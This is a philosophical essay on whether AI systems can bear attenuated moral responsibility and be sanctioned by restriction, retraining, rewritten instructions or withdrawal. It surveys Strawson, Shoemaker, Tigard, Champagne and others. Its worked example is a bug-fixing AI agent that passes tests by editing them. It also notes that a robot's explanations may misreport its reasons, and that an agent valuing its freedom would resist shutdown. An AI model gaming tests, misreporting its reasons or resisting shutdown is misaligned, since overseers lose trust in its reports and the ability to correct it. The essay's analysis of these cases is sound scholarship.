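# Attenuated responsibility for AI systems, and whether machines can be sanctioned by control, training and management

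## Responsibility in degrees, and the gap that machines are said to leave

Attenuated responsibility is a weaker or partial form of responsibility, such as we ascribe to children. Some philosophers think that a machine run by artificial intelligence (AI) can have it too. They think people can also sanction such a machine, that is, impose a response on it because it broke a norm, by restricting it, retraining it, rewriting its instructions or withdrawing it from use. Critics answer that these measures are only ways of managing a faulty product, and that only something that can suffer, understand blame or own its motives can be genuinely responsible.

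A possible case comes from the war in Libya. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, cites a 2020 United Nations expert report on the Kargu-2, a drone that may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. Suppose it did, and the attack was wrong. An army could ground the drone, change its software or scrap it, and the soldiers' families might well be angry with it. What would make any of this a way of holding the drone responsible, rather than just repairing it or cursing it?

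### What the word covers

A moral agent is a being whose actions we can judge right or wrong as its own. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, usually because it can suffer or has interests. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, because it cannot do wrong. The soldiers in Libya were certainly patients, but it is an open question whether the drone was an agent. If it was, it may have been an agent without being a patient. Few familiar things are like that, though a company perhaps comes nearest.

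Responsibility also has several senses. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is among the causes. In the Cambridge chapter's example, a scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she drops the tube because she wants her colleagues dead, she is morally responsible as well, and others may rightly blame or punish her. Legal responsibility depends on what the law attaches to an event. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for harm without proof of fault, so a manufacturer may owe damages even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. A court could therefore decide who must compensate a drone's victims without deciding whether anyone, or anything, was to blame. The philosophical dispute is about moral responsibility, since no one doubts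 that the drone can be a cause and legislators can assign liability more or less as they choose.

Most theorists set at least two conditions for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The agent must have the right sort of control over what it does, which someone acting at gunpoint lacks. It must also know certain things, such as what it is doing and which moral reasons bear on it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a supplier mislabelled the bottle fails that condition, provided that she had no reason to check. (The same encyclopedia's entry on computing, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), divides control into causal influence and free choice, and so arrives at three conditions.)

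Machines come close to meeting both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a program that learns to play Atari video games. The program adjusts its actions to the circumstances to reach its goal, which is much of what philosophers mean by control, and it chooses those actions using what it has learned about their effects. Yet nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the Earth from aliens in Space Invaders, so it must lack something that responsibility requires. The entry's candidates include long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness and control over one's own aims.

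A language model is a harder case than an Atari player, because it can discuss whether a request is cruel and so at least appears to have access to moral reasons. Some of the differences between humans and machines will probably shrink, according to the entry. The difference in control over one's own aims seems more likely to last, because engineers set a machine's aims from outside. But no human meets the strictest form of that requirement either. If an agent must have chosen the values from which it chooses, it must have chosen those from earlier values, and so on without end.

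### Resentment and the objective attitude

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility differently, starting with what it is like to deal with other people. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson counts resentment, gratitude and forgiveness among the reactive attitudes, which are our responses to the good will, ill will or indifference of others. These attitudes rest on a demand that people show us some degree of regard. We also make that demand on behalf of others and feel indignation when someone flouts it, and we feel guilt when we fail to meet it ourselves.

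We may stop resenting someone for two different reasons. "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" change our view of the injury, but leave the man as open to resentment as before if he does something worse tomorrow. "He's only a child" changes our view of the agent. It suspends the whole range of reactive attitudes toward him, because we cannot make the usual demand of him. Philosophers now call the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits to Gary Watson. If the Kargu-2 fired because ice had blocked its camera, that would be an excuse, but only if the drone were something we could otherwise blame. "It's only a machine" is an exemption, and it covers everything the drone will ever do.

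We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward people we exempt from responsibility. We see them as objects of policy or treatment, as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can talk and even negotiate with such a person, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

Strawson's verbs for the objective attitude also describe the proposed sanctions for machines, which consist of managing, treating and training. Engineers even use "training" as their technical term for adjusting a model's parameters. A critic can therefore say that anyone who proposes these sanctions already admits that the machine stands outside responsibility. Strawson leaves the defender a little room, because he admits to working with "crude dichotomies" and says that the objective and participant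 attitudes do not altogether exclude each other. He points out that we sometimes look at normal adults objectively too, as an aid to policy or as a rest from the strains of involvement. A probation officer, for example, might resent a client and manage him in the same afternoon. But a machine may not be a fitting target for resentment, as the client is, and the overlap between the two attitudes does not make it one.

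### Responsible in one sense, exempt in another

Watson's later work shows why it is too simple to treat an agent as either exempt or not, as the account so far has done. He was responding to Susan Wolf, who in 1990 criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever flows from their own values. Those values may be the product of a traumatic childhood, and Wolf thought that tracing a bad act to a self formed in that way gave only a superficial sort of responsibility. Watson replied in 1996 that learning what a person stands for is not superficial. He called this face of responsibility attributability, the sense in which an act shows the agent's character or commitments. But he agreed with Wolf that blame involves more than this. When we hold people accountable, we make demands on them and treat them adversely if they fail, which raises questions of fairness. A man's cruelty may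 be fully his own while his squalid upbringing still gives us reason to treat him less harshly.

Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, states Watson's test for accountability this way: an agent is accountable for an act if others can fairly sanction the agent for it. Defenders of machine sanctions therefore have to show that sanctioning a machine can be fair. Suppose an engineer shows that a harmful act came from stable tendencies in a model and not from a glitch or a user's trick. That would be evidence for something like attributability, but it would not yet show that a sanction, as opposed to a repair, is a fair response to the model.

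*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), an article by the philosopher David Shoemaker, distinguishes three conceptions of responsibility. It argues that a theory of T. M. Scanlon's merges attributability with answerability and neglects accountability. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), ties each conception to a different thing that we care about in other people. The table follows Matthew Talbert's account of the book in a 2016 review.

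| Sense | What we assess | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration or disdain | Cares or commitments that the act expresses |
| Answerability | Judgement | Approval or disapproval | The ability to weigh reasons on both sides, so that "why this and not that?" is a sensible question |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude or anger | Enough empathy to take up the other person's point of view |

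A dog that knocks a vase off a table with its tail is responsible for the damage only in the sense that it caused it. We may scold the dog, but the broken vase does not show what the dog stands for, and it would be odd to ask the dog for its reasons. Talbert notes that animals and very young children may lack a character in the relevant sense, which would exempt them even from disdain.

By contrast, if an eight-year-old hits her brother, a parent can ask her why, expect her to see that it hurt, and send her to say sorry. It would still be wrong to blame her as one would blame an adult. She seems to have every ability in the table, but only partly developed, so her responsibility is a matter of degree.

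A person with psychopathy may be cruel, and on Shoemaker's account the cruelty is attributable to him, so disdain is a fitting response. But he has serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons, and his capacity for empathy is poor. Holding someone accountable involves anger, and with it a demand that he appreciate what he has done, which a person with psychopathy cannot take in. He is therefore exempt from accountability, and largely from answerability as well. Some people with mild intellectual disabilities, by contrast, may be poor targets for criticism of their judgement, though it is fair to demand that they feel what they have done.

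So "weaker responsibility" can mean having all the relevant abilities in part, like the child, or having some and lacking others, like the person with psychopathy. It is easy to confuse the two when arguing about machines. A machine that states reasons fluently and feels nothing would not closely resemble either, but it would be closer to the second. The comparison with children is more comfortable because children grow up, but it needs a separate argument.

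Talbert doubts that blame must always aim to affect the one blamed. People are angry with the dead, and with hardened Mafiosi whom they have no hope of moving, and this anger does not seem misplaced. Some blame may simply be a recognition that another intelligent being has treated us with unjustifiable cruelty. If he is right, a machine's inability to take blame to heart would not exempt it from every kind of blame. To be blamed in this way, however, it would still have to be capable of cruelty and not just of doing harm, and Talbert's argument does not help settle whether machines are.

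### Does being responsible come before holding responsible?

All these theorists assume that exemptions can be correct or mistaken, but they disagree about what makes them so. On the property view, being responsible is a fact about the agent that comes before any practice of holding people responsible. On the process view, the practice comes first. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, 2025) uses the terms "response independence" and "response dependence" and puts the contrast roughly as follows. For the process theorist, an agent is responsible for an outcome if and only if people typically hold it responsible. For the property theorist, it is appropriate to hold an agent responsible if and only if it is responsible independently of what people do. Strawson is the usual source of the process view, although how far he held it is a matter of interpretation.

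An obvious objection to the process view is that whole communities can get responsibility wrong. If most people began to blame toddlers as they blame adults, toddlers would not become blameworthy. Shoemaker (2017) reports a similar objection by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that a society that held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible would be mistaken, and that Strawson's theory risks blurring the difference between being responsible and being held responsible. Process theorists usually answer that a response must also be fitting, so majority agreement is not enough. R. Jay Wallace gives a bolder reply. He finds it hard to make sense of facts about responsibility that are wholly separate from our practices but still determine whether those practices are correct, so he looks for the standard inside the practices, in their commitment to fairness. This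 seems a reasonable answer to the charge that the process view would make any practice of blame correct. It also brings back part of the property view, since whether it is fair to blame someone depends heavily on what that person is able to do.

Oimann and Tollon argue that the dispute over responsibility for machines repeats this older one, as "old wine in new bottles". Of the seven authors they examine, Robert Sparrow, known for his argument about autonomous weapons, and Heather Roff look for capacities such as autonomy and control, and conclude that nobody is responsible for some harms. John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich also look for capacities but find no gap in responsibility. Himmelreich's reason is that a commander who cannot control what a weapon does can still control the risk of its doing harm. Daniel Tigard, who regards responsibility as a flexible practice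 with several forms, and Mark Coeckelbergh start from the practice and also find no gap. None of the seven combines this process view with a belief in the gap.

Oimann and Tollon sort authors by vocabulary, which is imprecise. They put Danaher on the property side because he mentions "the right capacities", although much of his argument concerns a psychological urge to punish. Their sample of seven authors is also small, as they partly concede. Even so, their diagnosis explains a good deal of why the two sides talk past each other. Property theorists who hear that people readily blame robots will reply that people make mistakes, and process theorists will ask why a robot's lack of autonomy should settle anything. Oimann and Tollon suggest Michael McKenna's "conversational" theory as a possible way to connect the two views, since McKenna denies that either being responsible or holding responsible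 is more basic than the other.

### Desert and usefulness

A second old dispute concerns what punishment is for. Retributive justifications hold that we punish people because they deserve it, while forward-looking ones hold that we punish for the good it will do, for instance by deterring or reforming. Strawson opens his lecture with this dispute, between philosophers who defend punishment because it regulates behaviour effectively and others who object that just punishment implies guilt. Moritz Schlick stated a very pure version of the forward-looking view in 1930, when he wrote that to ask who is responsible is to ask about the "correct point of application of the motive". Any machine that changes its behaviour under reward and penalty would qualify as responsible by that standard, but so would a dog, which suggests that the standard is too generous.

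Wallace objects that such a view omits the attitude in blame, which looks back at the particular person who did wrong, whereas the search for good effects may lead to anyone our responses can influence. In exceptional cases, it may even recommend treating an innocent person as guilty. In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy-Hiller treats the role of deserved harm as the most basic division in the theory of responsibility. The camps overlap, however. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's own defence of our practices as consequentialist, or based on their effects, and Manuel Vargas justifies the system of praise and blame as a whole by its power to cultivate moral agency. Retraining a machine is easy to defend by its effects, but it is much harder to say what a machine could deserve.

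### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no one, human or machine, seems fairly to blame. Oimann and Tollon quote him as saying that, for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He was concerned with machines that go on learning in use, which may do things their makers could neither predict nor prevent. The humans then fail the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility, and on the standard theories the machine is not enough of an agent to bear the blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) restates the result as a dilemma in which society must either give up on holding people responsible for what learning machines do or stop using the machines.

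In the gap that Matthias describes, even a perfect investigation would find no culprit. This differs from cases where people are responsible but blame is hard to assign. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. As *Computing and Moral Responsibility* recounts, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Many people could have acted differently, so they shared responsibility, even though it was hard to divide among them.

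Philosophers disagree about whether real cases are like that. Even if the Kargu-2 attacked on its own, somebody had launched it, and Himmelreich would say that whoever did so controlled the risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also denies that autonomous systems must leave a gap, and adds that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the gap more seriously but think it is less new. They argue that Matthias found one of four gaps, the gap in culpability, and that bureaucracies and corporations were producing such gaps before machines could learn. With such a gap, they add, designers and operators who can always point to a legitimate excuse have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people lose a proper target for their resentment.

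Oimann and Tollon distinguish three responses to the gap. The first is to show that some human being meets the usual conditions for responsibility after all. The second is to accept that these harms are accidents and try to unlearn the wish to blame. The third is to change the conditions. Attenuated responsibility does this by weakening them for machines, so that a machine can be held responsible when no person qualifies. At best, this would fill part of the gap. Grounding a drone may prevent the next attack, but it doesn't compensate the families of the dead, and it addresses their anger only if a drone can be responsible in a sense that makes anger at it appropriate.

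## The argument that a machine can be responsible in a weaker sense

In 1983 an American jury awarded $10 million to the family of Robert Williams, whom a factory robot had killed. The jurors could decide who should pay without asking whether the robot had done wrong. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, cites the case and takes up that further question. Tigard, a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich, thinks we can hold some machines responsible themselves, though in a weaker sense than we apply to one another. He declines to choose between the property view and the process view, which he treats as two ends of a spectrum. His argument has five steps:

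1. Moral agency and moral responsibility come apart, so doubts about whether a machine is a full moral agent do not settle whether we can hold it responsible.
2. Holding others responsible is at least partly a practice, made up of attitudes and demands. It is more than the detection of a fact about them.
3. We already adapt this practice to agents at the margins, such as children and people with psychopathy.
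4. Some of the practice serves to improve future conduct.
5. We can therefore adapt it to machines too, by responding to what they do in ways that change what they do next.

Full moral agents often escape responsibility for a particular act, like the nurse who injects the wrong drug because of a false label. Tigard's first step requires the reverse, which is harder to accept, that we can hold something responsible although it falls short of full moral agency. The nearest example in his article is the company. He notes that we fine companies even though a company is unlikely to respond to a fine in the right way. But a company is made up of people who want to avoid another fine, and a delivery robot is not.

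He uses the plea of ignorance to illustrate how responsibility can depend on a practice. Someone who says "I didn't know" is trying to escape blame by denying that she was fully an agent in the matter. Someone who replies "you should have known" rejects the plea and treats her as an agent again. The two seem to be deciding how much to expect of her as well as reporting how responsible she was. Facts about her still limit what anyone can reasonably say, since "you should have known" is false if she had no way of finding out.

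The appeal to agents at the margins shows that we adapt our practice to what an agent can do, but not that the practice extends to something with none of the relevant abilities. We adapt it to a small child mostly by dropping parts of it, such as the harsher kinds of blame. We still explain, insist on an apology and perhaps impose a mild penalty, because the child can already half understand these things. For a person with psychopathy, Shoemaker would have us drop accountability altogether. The defender therefore still has to say which of the relevant abilities a machine has.

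As for future conduct, Tigard is thinking of machines that learn norms "bottom-up", from experience and people's reactions, instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. He also points to research on systems that recognise human emotions. If a machine could detect that someone was angry with it and adjust, anger would affect its behaviour in some of the ways it affects ours. The argument is weakest for systems that have overtaken humans in general intelligence, which are the ones people would most want to keep in check. Tigard expects such sanctions to work less well on them, and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on the limits of controlling AI by incentives.

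He also says that treating machines as something like moral agents may keep us considerate toward each other, much as Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to humans. This second benefit is easily confused with the first. In 2018, for example, Google gave its voice assistant a feature that encouraged users to say "please". Keeping people considerate may be a good reason to teach a child not to shout at a smart speaker, but it is an equally good reason to teach the child not to shout at a doll, so it can't help to show that the speaker is responsible for anything.

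Even if we grant the first four steps, the conclusion does not quite follow. Turning down a thermostat is also a response that changes what a machine does next, but it is not a way of holding the machine responsible. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the practice of holding responsible is still that practice once we adapt it to machines. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks what goods blame and praise bring. If we knew that, we would at least know what a machine version had to preserve.

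### What Tigard concedes

Tigard calls the responsibility he describes "non-natural", and in his subtitle he promises to explain how we can *and cannot* hold machines responsible. He allows that machines may not be responsible at all on a strict property view. He also admits that attributing a character to a machine is odd, and that his account differs from the robust sorts of responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents. He accepts that his account will not satisfy readers who share Wallace's objections to purely forward-looking accounts of blame.

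Tigard's concession about character is a bigger problem for his argument than he suggests. He borrows Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility, and the one he wants for machines is accountability, the sense that fits sanctions. If attributing character to machines is odd, then attributability is weak and his argument has to rest on accountability. But accountability as Shoemaker defines it requires empathy, so a machine that feels nothing would be exempt from it, as a person with psychopathy is.

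In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, a short clarification, Tigard (2021) acknowledges departing from Shoemaker's investigation of natural subjects and takes the blame for any distortion. He can therefore use the names of Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility without adopting the reasons behind them. His own reason for calling a machine accountable has to be that sanctions do for machines some of what they do for people.

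### Whether we must first settle what the machine is

The clarification was a reply to *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), a commentary in the same journal by Marc Champagne, a philosopher at Kwantlen Polytechnic University in Canada. Champagne thinks we cannot skip ontology, the study of what things really are. When asked why we hold someone responsible, we normally answer that she *is* responsible. He says new notions such as artificial moral responsibility may become acceptable, but only after someone has dealt with the question of what robots are.

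Champagne's main argument is a thought experiment. You are on holiday in China when officials arrest you as a spy and demand to know where you have hidden a briefcase. You say that you don't know, which is also what a real spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame you. Their blame does not make you know where the briefcase is. He says that a robot likewise lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, even if its answers are just like a person's, and that blaming it cannot supply them.

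This argument refutes the view that blaming someone makes them blameworthy, but little else. The traveller is innocent by the standards of the people who blame her, so they would have to withdraw the blame if they learned the truth. With a robot that has injured someone, both sides may agree on exactly what it did and still disagree about which standards apply to it. A better version of the argument would start from the standards themselves. When we blame people, we give great weight to what they knew and intended, so a robot without knowledge or intentions is not blameworthy by our existing standards. Tigard would then have to defend changing those standards for robots and could not rely on our current practice.

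Champagne's other well-known case, taken from a Canadian news report, weakens his argument. Health officials in Quebec dismissed a woman who had nursed patients for 20 years after discovering that she had no nursing degree. Nobody could point to any harm she had done, yet people were sure that she was not a real nurse. Champagne concludes that we care about what is real as well as about what works. But the woman lacked a qualification and a valid licence, which colleges and licensing boards confer, so being a real nurse depends on a social practice. If responsibility were like that, a community could set up a procedure for granting it to robots. It seems unlikely that responsibility is much like a nursing licence, but the example doesn't show that they differ.

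Champagne is more persuasive about explanations. We expect responsible agents to justify what they did, and engineers now build robots that can describe their own goals. He cites roboticists who found that the parts of a model that most increase people's trust need not be the parts that perform the task best, because designers optimise the two for different things. A robot could therefore act on one set of principles and report another, so its explanation, however fluent, would be poor evidence of why it acted.

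He adds that responsible agents must have "skin in the game", which a robot lacks because it has nothing vital to lose. One can think that machines lack responsibility without deciding whether a sanction must hurt, which is a question about punishment in particular.

Tigard replies that he meant the two "extremes" only as a device for drawing distinctions, and he doubts that many theorists hold either. He thinks Champagne himself leans toward the process view when he writes that someone a jury has found guilty "is (and thus was) guilty". He also rejects the claim that the property view is too long established to dislodge, citing Strawson's influence. His main point is that AI systems are too different in kind from us to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He argues that we should look for responsibility primarily in the natural moral community, the network of human relationships,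 even though that community now contains artificial agents.

The remark about the jury is unfair, since Champagne limits it to a proper method of inquiry and immediately adds that every human judgement can be mistaken. The point about Strawson is only a little better. Strawson's influence on philosophers shows that the property view has serious rivals, but Champagne was talking about what ordinary people will find convincing.

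Champagne has the stronger argument on the main issue, although most of his examples weaken his case. Tigard escapes the charge of confusing being held responsible with being responsible, because he concedes that machines are not candidates for our sort of responsibility. But when he locates responsibility in the human community, he describes the people who blame without explaining what makes some machines, and not others, suitable to blame. His own argument depends on such facts, because a machine must at least detect our response, learn from it and keep what it has learned. Some ontology is therefore mandatory, though perhaps much less than Champagne wants, since we could find out whether a machine learns without knowing whether it feels anything.

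### Three earlier proposals

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had already tried to avoid questions about minds. They argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. At the level they recommend, an agent is a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

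Floridi and Sanders imagine that H and W both look after hospital patients. Each monitors the patients, makes its own decisions and revises its procedures from experience. H kills a patient and W cures another. One of them is human and the other is software, but we can't tell from the description which is which, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. We can even give a program a moral threshold. For example, an email filter might count as good if it misdirects no more than a fixed percentage of messages.

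They call such an agent accountable, meaning that it is the source of the good or evil. To be responsible as well, it would need the right intentional states, such as knowing and meaning what it did. Oedipus killed his father without recognizing him, so he was accountable for the death but not responsible for it. This sense of "accountable" requires very little. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on why accountability for AI systems fails, quotes a standard definition by Mark Bovens, under which an accountable actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An email filter is not accountable in that sense or in Shoemaker's.

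Floridi and Sanders propose censuring an artificial agent by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. These measures correspond to social disapproval, isolation and capital punishment among humans, and they are close to the sanctions that defenders of machine responsibility now discuss. But Floridi and Sanders grant that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, and they compare correcting one to raising the banks of a river that floods, so their sanctions don't imply responsibility. Tigard says his approach differs from theirs because they expand the class of agents, whereas he is interested in how we hold others responsible. Unlike them, he then needs to explain how correcting a machine differs from controlling a flood.

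In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Bernd Stahl says that we ascribe responsibility to bring about a socially desirable state of affairs, usually through sanctions and above all through deterrence. On this view, the traditional conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge, freedom and emotion, matter because they make sanctions work. Computers don't meet these conditions, and Stahl says they cannot be punished because they have no fear. He also recognizes that even if it would be useful for computers to be responsible, it doesn't follow that they are. He therefore introduces the term quasi-responsibility for ascribing an outcome to a computer in order to attach sanctions to it, whether or not the computer meets the usual conditions.

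Stahl's example is the planning software that runs a large multinational company. Such a system may cause people to lose their jobs, and it contains so many people's work that nobody can trace its decisions to individuals. Stahl suggests treating the system itself as the subject of blame or financial liability. Customers might then stop using it, or a court might "sentence it to death" by banning it. In the end, he says, all of this translates back into the responsibility of persons. That makes the proposal easy to defend, because a ban can push vendors to build better software even if the software is unaware of it. Closing a dangerous bridge similarly gives engineers a reason to build safer ones without making the bridge responsible. But because the ban works through people, the proposal gives little support to the idea that we can hold the machine itself to a standard.

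Mark Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, bases responsibility on appearance instead. He argues against the standard account, which he takes from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, that moral agency requires free choice, knowledge of right and wrong, and consciousness. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma holds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. Coeckelbergh objects that we have no direct access to anyone's mental states, so juries, like the rest of us in daily life, judge people by how they appear. If a robot appeared to have the capacities of a moral agent, he argues, we would be justified in giving it virtual responsibility in proportion to that appearance. Virtual blame and punishment would follow, and the robot's seeming unhappy would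 be enough for them.

He is lukewarm about using the idea. He wrote that the robots of 2009 did not appear to be moral agents, and that until some did, we should blame their users and designers. He also doubts that virtual punishment would benefit society, and worries that it might make us less humane.

Using appearances as evidence is different from treating them as enough. A jury watches a defendant's face to find out what he meant to do, and if a hidden recording proved he had meant something else, his convincing manner would no longer count for much. Coeckelbergh makes the appearance itself the condition, at least for virtual responsibility. A manufacturer could then make a robot more responsible by giving it a sadder face. Coeckelbergh himself remarks that designers choose the masks robots wear. That ought to make us more suspicious of a robot's appearance than of a human defendant's,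 since nobody designed the defendant's face for the trial.

### What "attenuated" can mean

These authors do not all defend the same kind of attenuated responsibility. It can mean a lesser degree of ordinary responsibility, like a child's, or responsibility in only some of the ordinary senses. It can also mean a substitute practice that serves some of the same purposes as responsibility among people but has different conditions.

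| Author | What the machine has | What the machine must be like | Meaning of "attenuated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Accountability as a source of good or evil | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | One component of responsibility without the rest |
| Stahl | Quasi-responsibility | Such that blaming it is socially useful | Substitute practice |
| Coeckelbergh | Virtual responsibility | Apparently a moral agent | Substitute practice, in proportion to appearance |
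| Tigard | "Non-natural" responsibility | Open to change through our responses | Presented as some of the senses, but in substance a substitute practice |

None of the four says that a machine has a small amount of what adults have. Others come closer to saying so. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, note that some philosophers give robots a lesser responsibility while denying them the full kind. They reject even the possibility, arguing that a product of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, suggests holding AI models accountable, as we do people, to the degree that each can take moral reasons into account.

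Treating machines as responsible to a lesser degree needs no new concept, but it requires a machine to have at least some of each ability that responsibility involves. A machine with no empathy at all would not qualify. Saying that machines are responsible only in some senses avoids this difficulty, and a model that acts from stable tendencies might well be responsible in the sense of attributability. But sanctions belong to accountability, the sense a machine is least likely to satisfy.

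The case for sanctioning machines therefore depends mostly on the substitute practice. Defenders of that practice give up the claim that machines are responsible in any established sense, but they can still claim that the new practice resembles the old one closely enough to deserve a related name. Stahl's version resembles it only in its effects on people. Tigard's would resemble it more closely, because he wants the response to act on the machine itself and improve its conduct, as a reproach can improve a person's.

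### Language models

None of the four proposals in the table is about language models. Language models most obviously change the part of the argument that depends on appearance. Coeckelbergh thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build a robot that seemed to apply moral principles or use moral imagination. A language model can appear to do both fairly convincingly, and it can also apologise. On his account it may now qualify for virtual responsibility, in which case users and designers would no longer be the only candidates for blame.

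The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that we should hesitate to infer responsibility from an AI system's ability to give reasons. Throughout history, anyone who could give reasons for an action could also be held responsible for it, so people tested for responsibility by asking for reasons and never had to ask whether one could exist without the other. Language models reproduce the reason-giving, so the test can't show whether they have whatever else responsibility requires.

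Two papers from 2026 argue that it isn't. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) allows that we can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, but denies that the model owns them as commitments or produces them under the guidance of reasons. It argues this on the grounds that models learn to predict the next word or word fragment and then draw their output from a range of probable ones. That description is accurate, but it may not show that reasons don't guide the output. A process can involve chance at the last step and still be sensitive to reasons in every earlier step, so we would need to know what determines the probabilities.

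*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises a stronger objection, because it concerns the practice that defenders of machine responsibility rely on. People who talk to one another keep track of what each speaker has committed himself to and hold him to it. The paper argues that we can assess a language model's words in this way, but the model does not itself keep track of commitments, and it concludes that accountability cannot pass to machines. If that is right, machines are involved in the moral community without being participants in it. Tigard could accept much of this, since he too finds responsibility primarily among humans. But he would find it harder to describe our responses to the machine as moral demands, because a demand is normally something the other party can accept or dispute.

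The substitute practice only requires the machine to change, and recent work on this point is more encouraging to its defenders. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that capable AI agents already respond to incentives, including liability and punishment. Training builds some of these responses into a model. Others arise while it is working, provided that the legal consequence actually helps or hinders the agent's goals and the agent learns of it. The paper states explicitly that it means nothing more than this by calling AIs agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and describes a sanction as corrective feedback that lets an agent learn from its errors, perhaps the most important function of sanctions in the paper's view.

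*Governing AI Agents* (2025) is more doubtful, because AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement could deter them. Some may be just as indifferent to their reputation. Designers could give them such values, but an agent that cared about its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an agent that sells concert tickets could have reason to avoid a fine even if it did not care about money for its own sake, if the fine would close its account and stop it selling tickets. But it would be responding to the fine as an obstacle to its task, much as it would respond to a broken payment system.

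That is different from learning because someone disapproves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a band of hunters that sanctioned a member named Cephu. Anyone in the band could join in, however low in status, and the sanction ended when he rejoined the group. The paper proposes an equivalent for AI agents, in which other agents limit their dealings with one that has broken a rule and restore them once it has made amends. Because language models learn from human writing, they might also respond to plain disapproval from other agents. According to the paper, it is unknown whether such signals change what an agent does later. Tigard's argument needs evidence of this kind of change, because a machine that changed its behavior only when a fine blocked its task would be responding to the fine and not to the blame.

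## How a machine is sanctioned: restriction, retraining, rewriting and withdrawal

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to fix bugs and requires each fix to pass automatic tests. The company discovers that the agent often passes by editing the tests and leaving the bug in place. It has several possible responses, with quite different effects. It can take away some of the agent's permissions, change its instructions, retrain it, edit its code or parameters, suspend it or delete it, but it can't jail the agent or dock its pay.

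One way to compare the company's measures is by the usual aims of punishment, which Abbott and Sarch review in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Incapacitation, such as imprisonment, stops offenders from committing further crimes while the restraint lasts. Deterrence gives would-be offenders a reason to refrain, and is called specific if it works on the offender and general if it works on others. Rehabilitation changes offenders so that they are less likely to offend again, by helping them see what they did wrong or teaching them a skill. Punishment also condemns the act and reaffirms the victim's rights. Some theorists would add repair, in which the offender makes good the harm. Abbott and Sarch also discuss retribution, but the company's measures could serve that aim only if a machine can deserve to lose something.

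### What each measure changes

The mildest measure is to restrict what the agent may do. The company can make the test files read-only, have a programmer approve every change, or let the agent work only on documentation. The model keeps its tendencies and would presumably edit the tests again if it could. Restriction is a form of incapacitation, but it is far more selective than prison because the company can block just one kind of act. A driving ban is perhaps the nearest human equivalent.

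Changing the instructions also leaves the model unaltered. Most deployed language models receive a standing text, called the system prompt, before each conversation, and the company can add a line that forbids editing tests. The agent then behaves differently, but its old conduct may return the same day if someone deletes the line. A new rule is hardly a penalty for an agent, or for an employee, unless it includes a consequence for disobeying. New instructions are the measure best suited to repair, because the company can tell the agent to restore the original tests and fix the bugs it skipped, while the other measures do not help the customers who ran into those bugs.

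Retraining changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely each output is. The developer sets the model many tasks like the one it cheated on and gives a low score to attempts that edit the tests. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make such attempts less likely. Nobody has to explain to the model what it did wrong. The change remains after the company restores the permissions and removes the extra instructions, so retraining looks like reform, at least for that one offence, though the improvement may not extend to other kinds of cheating.

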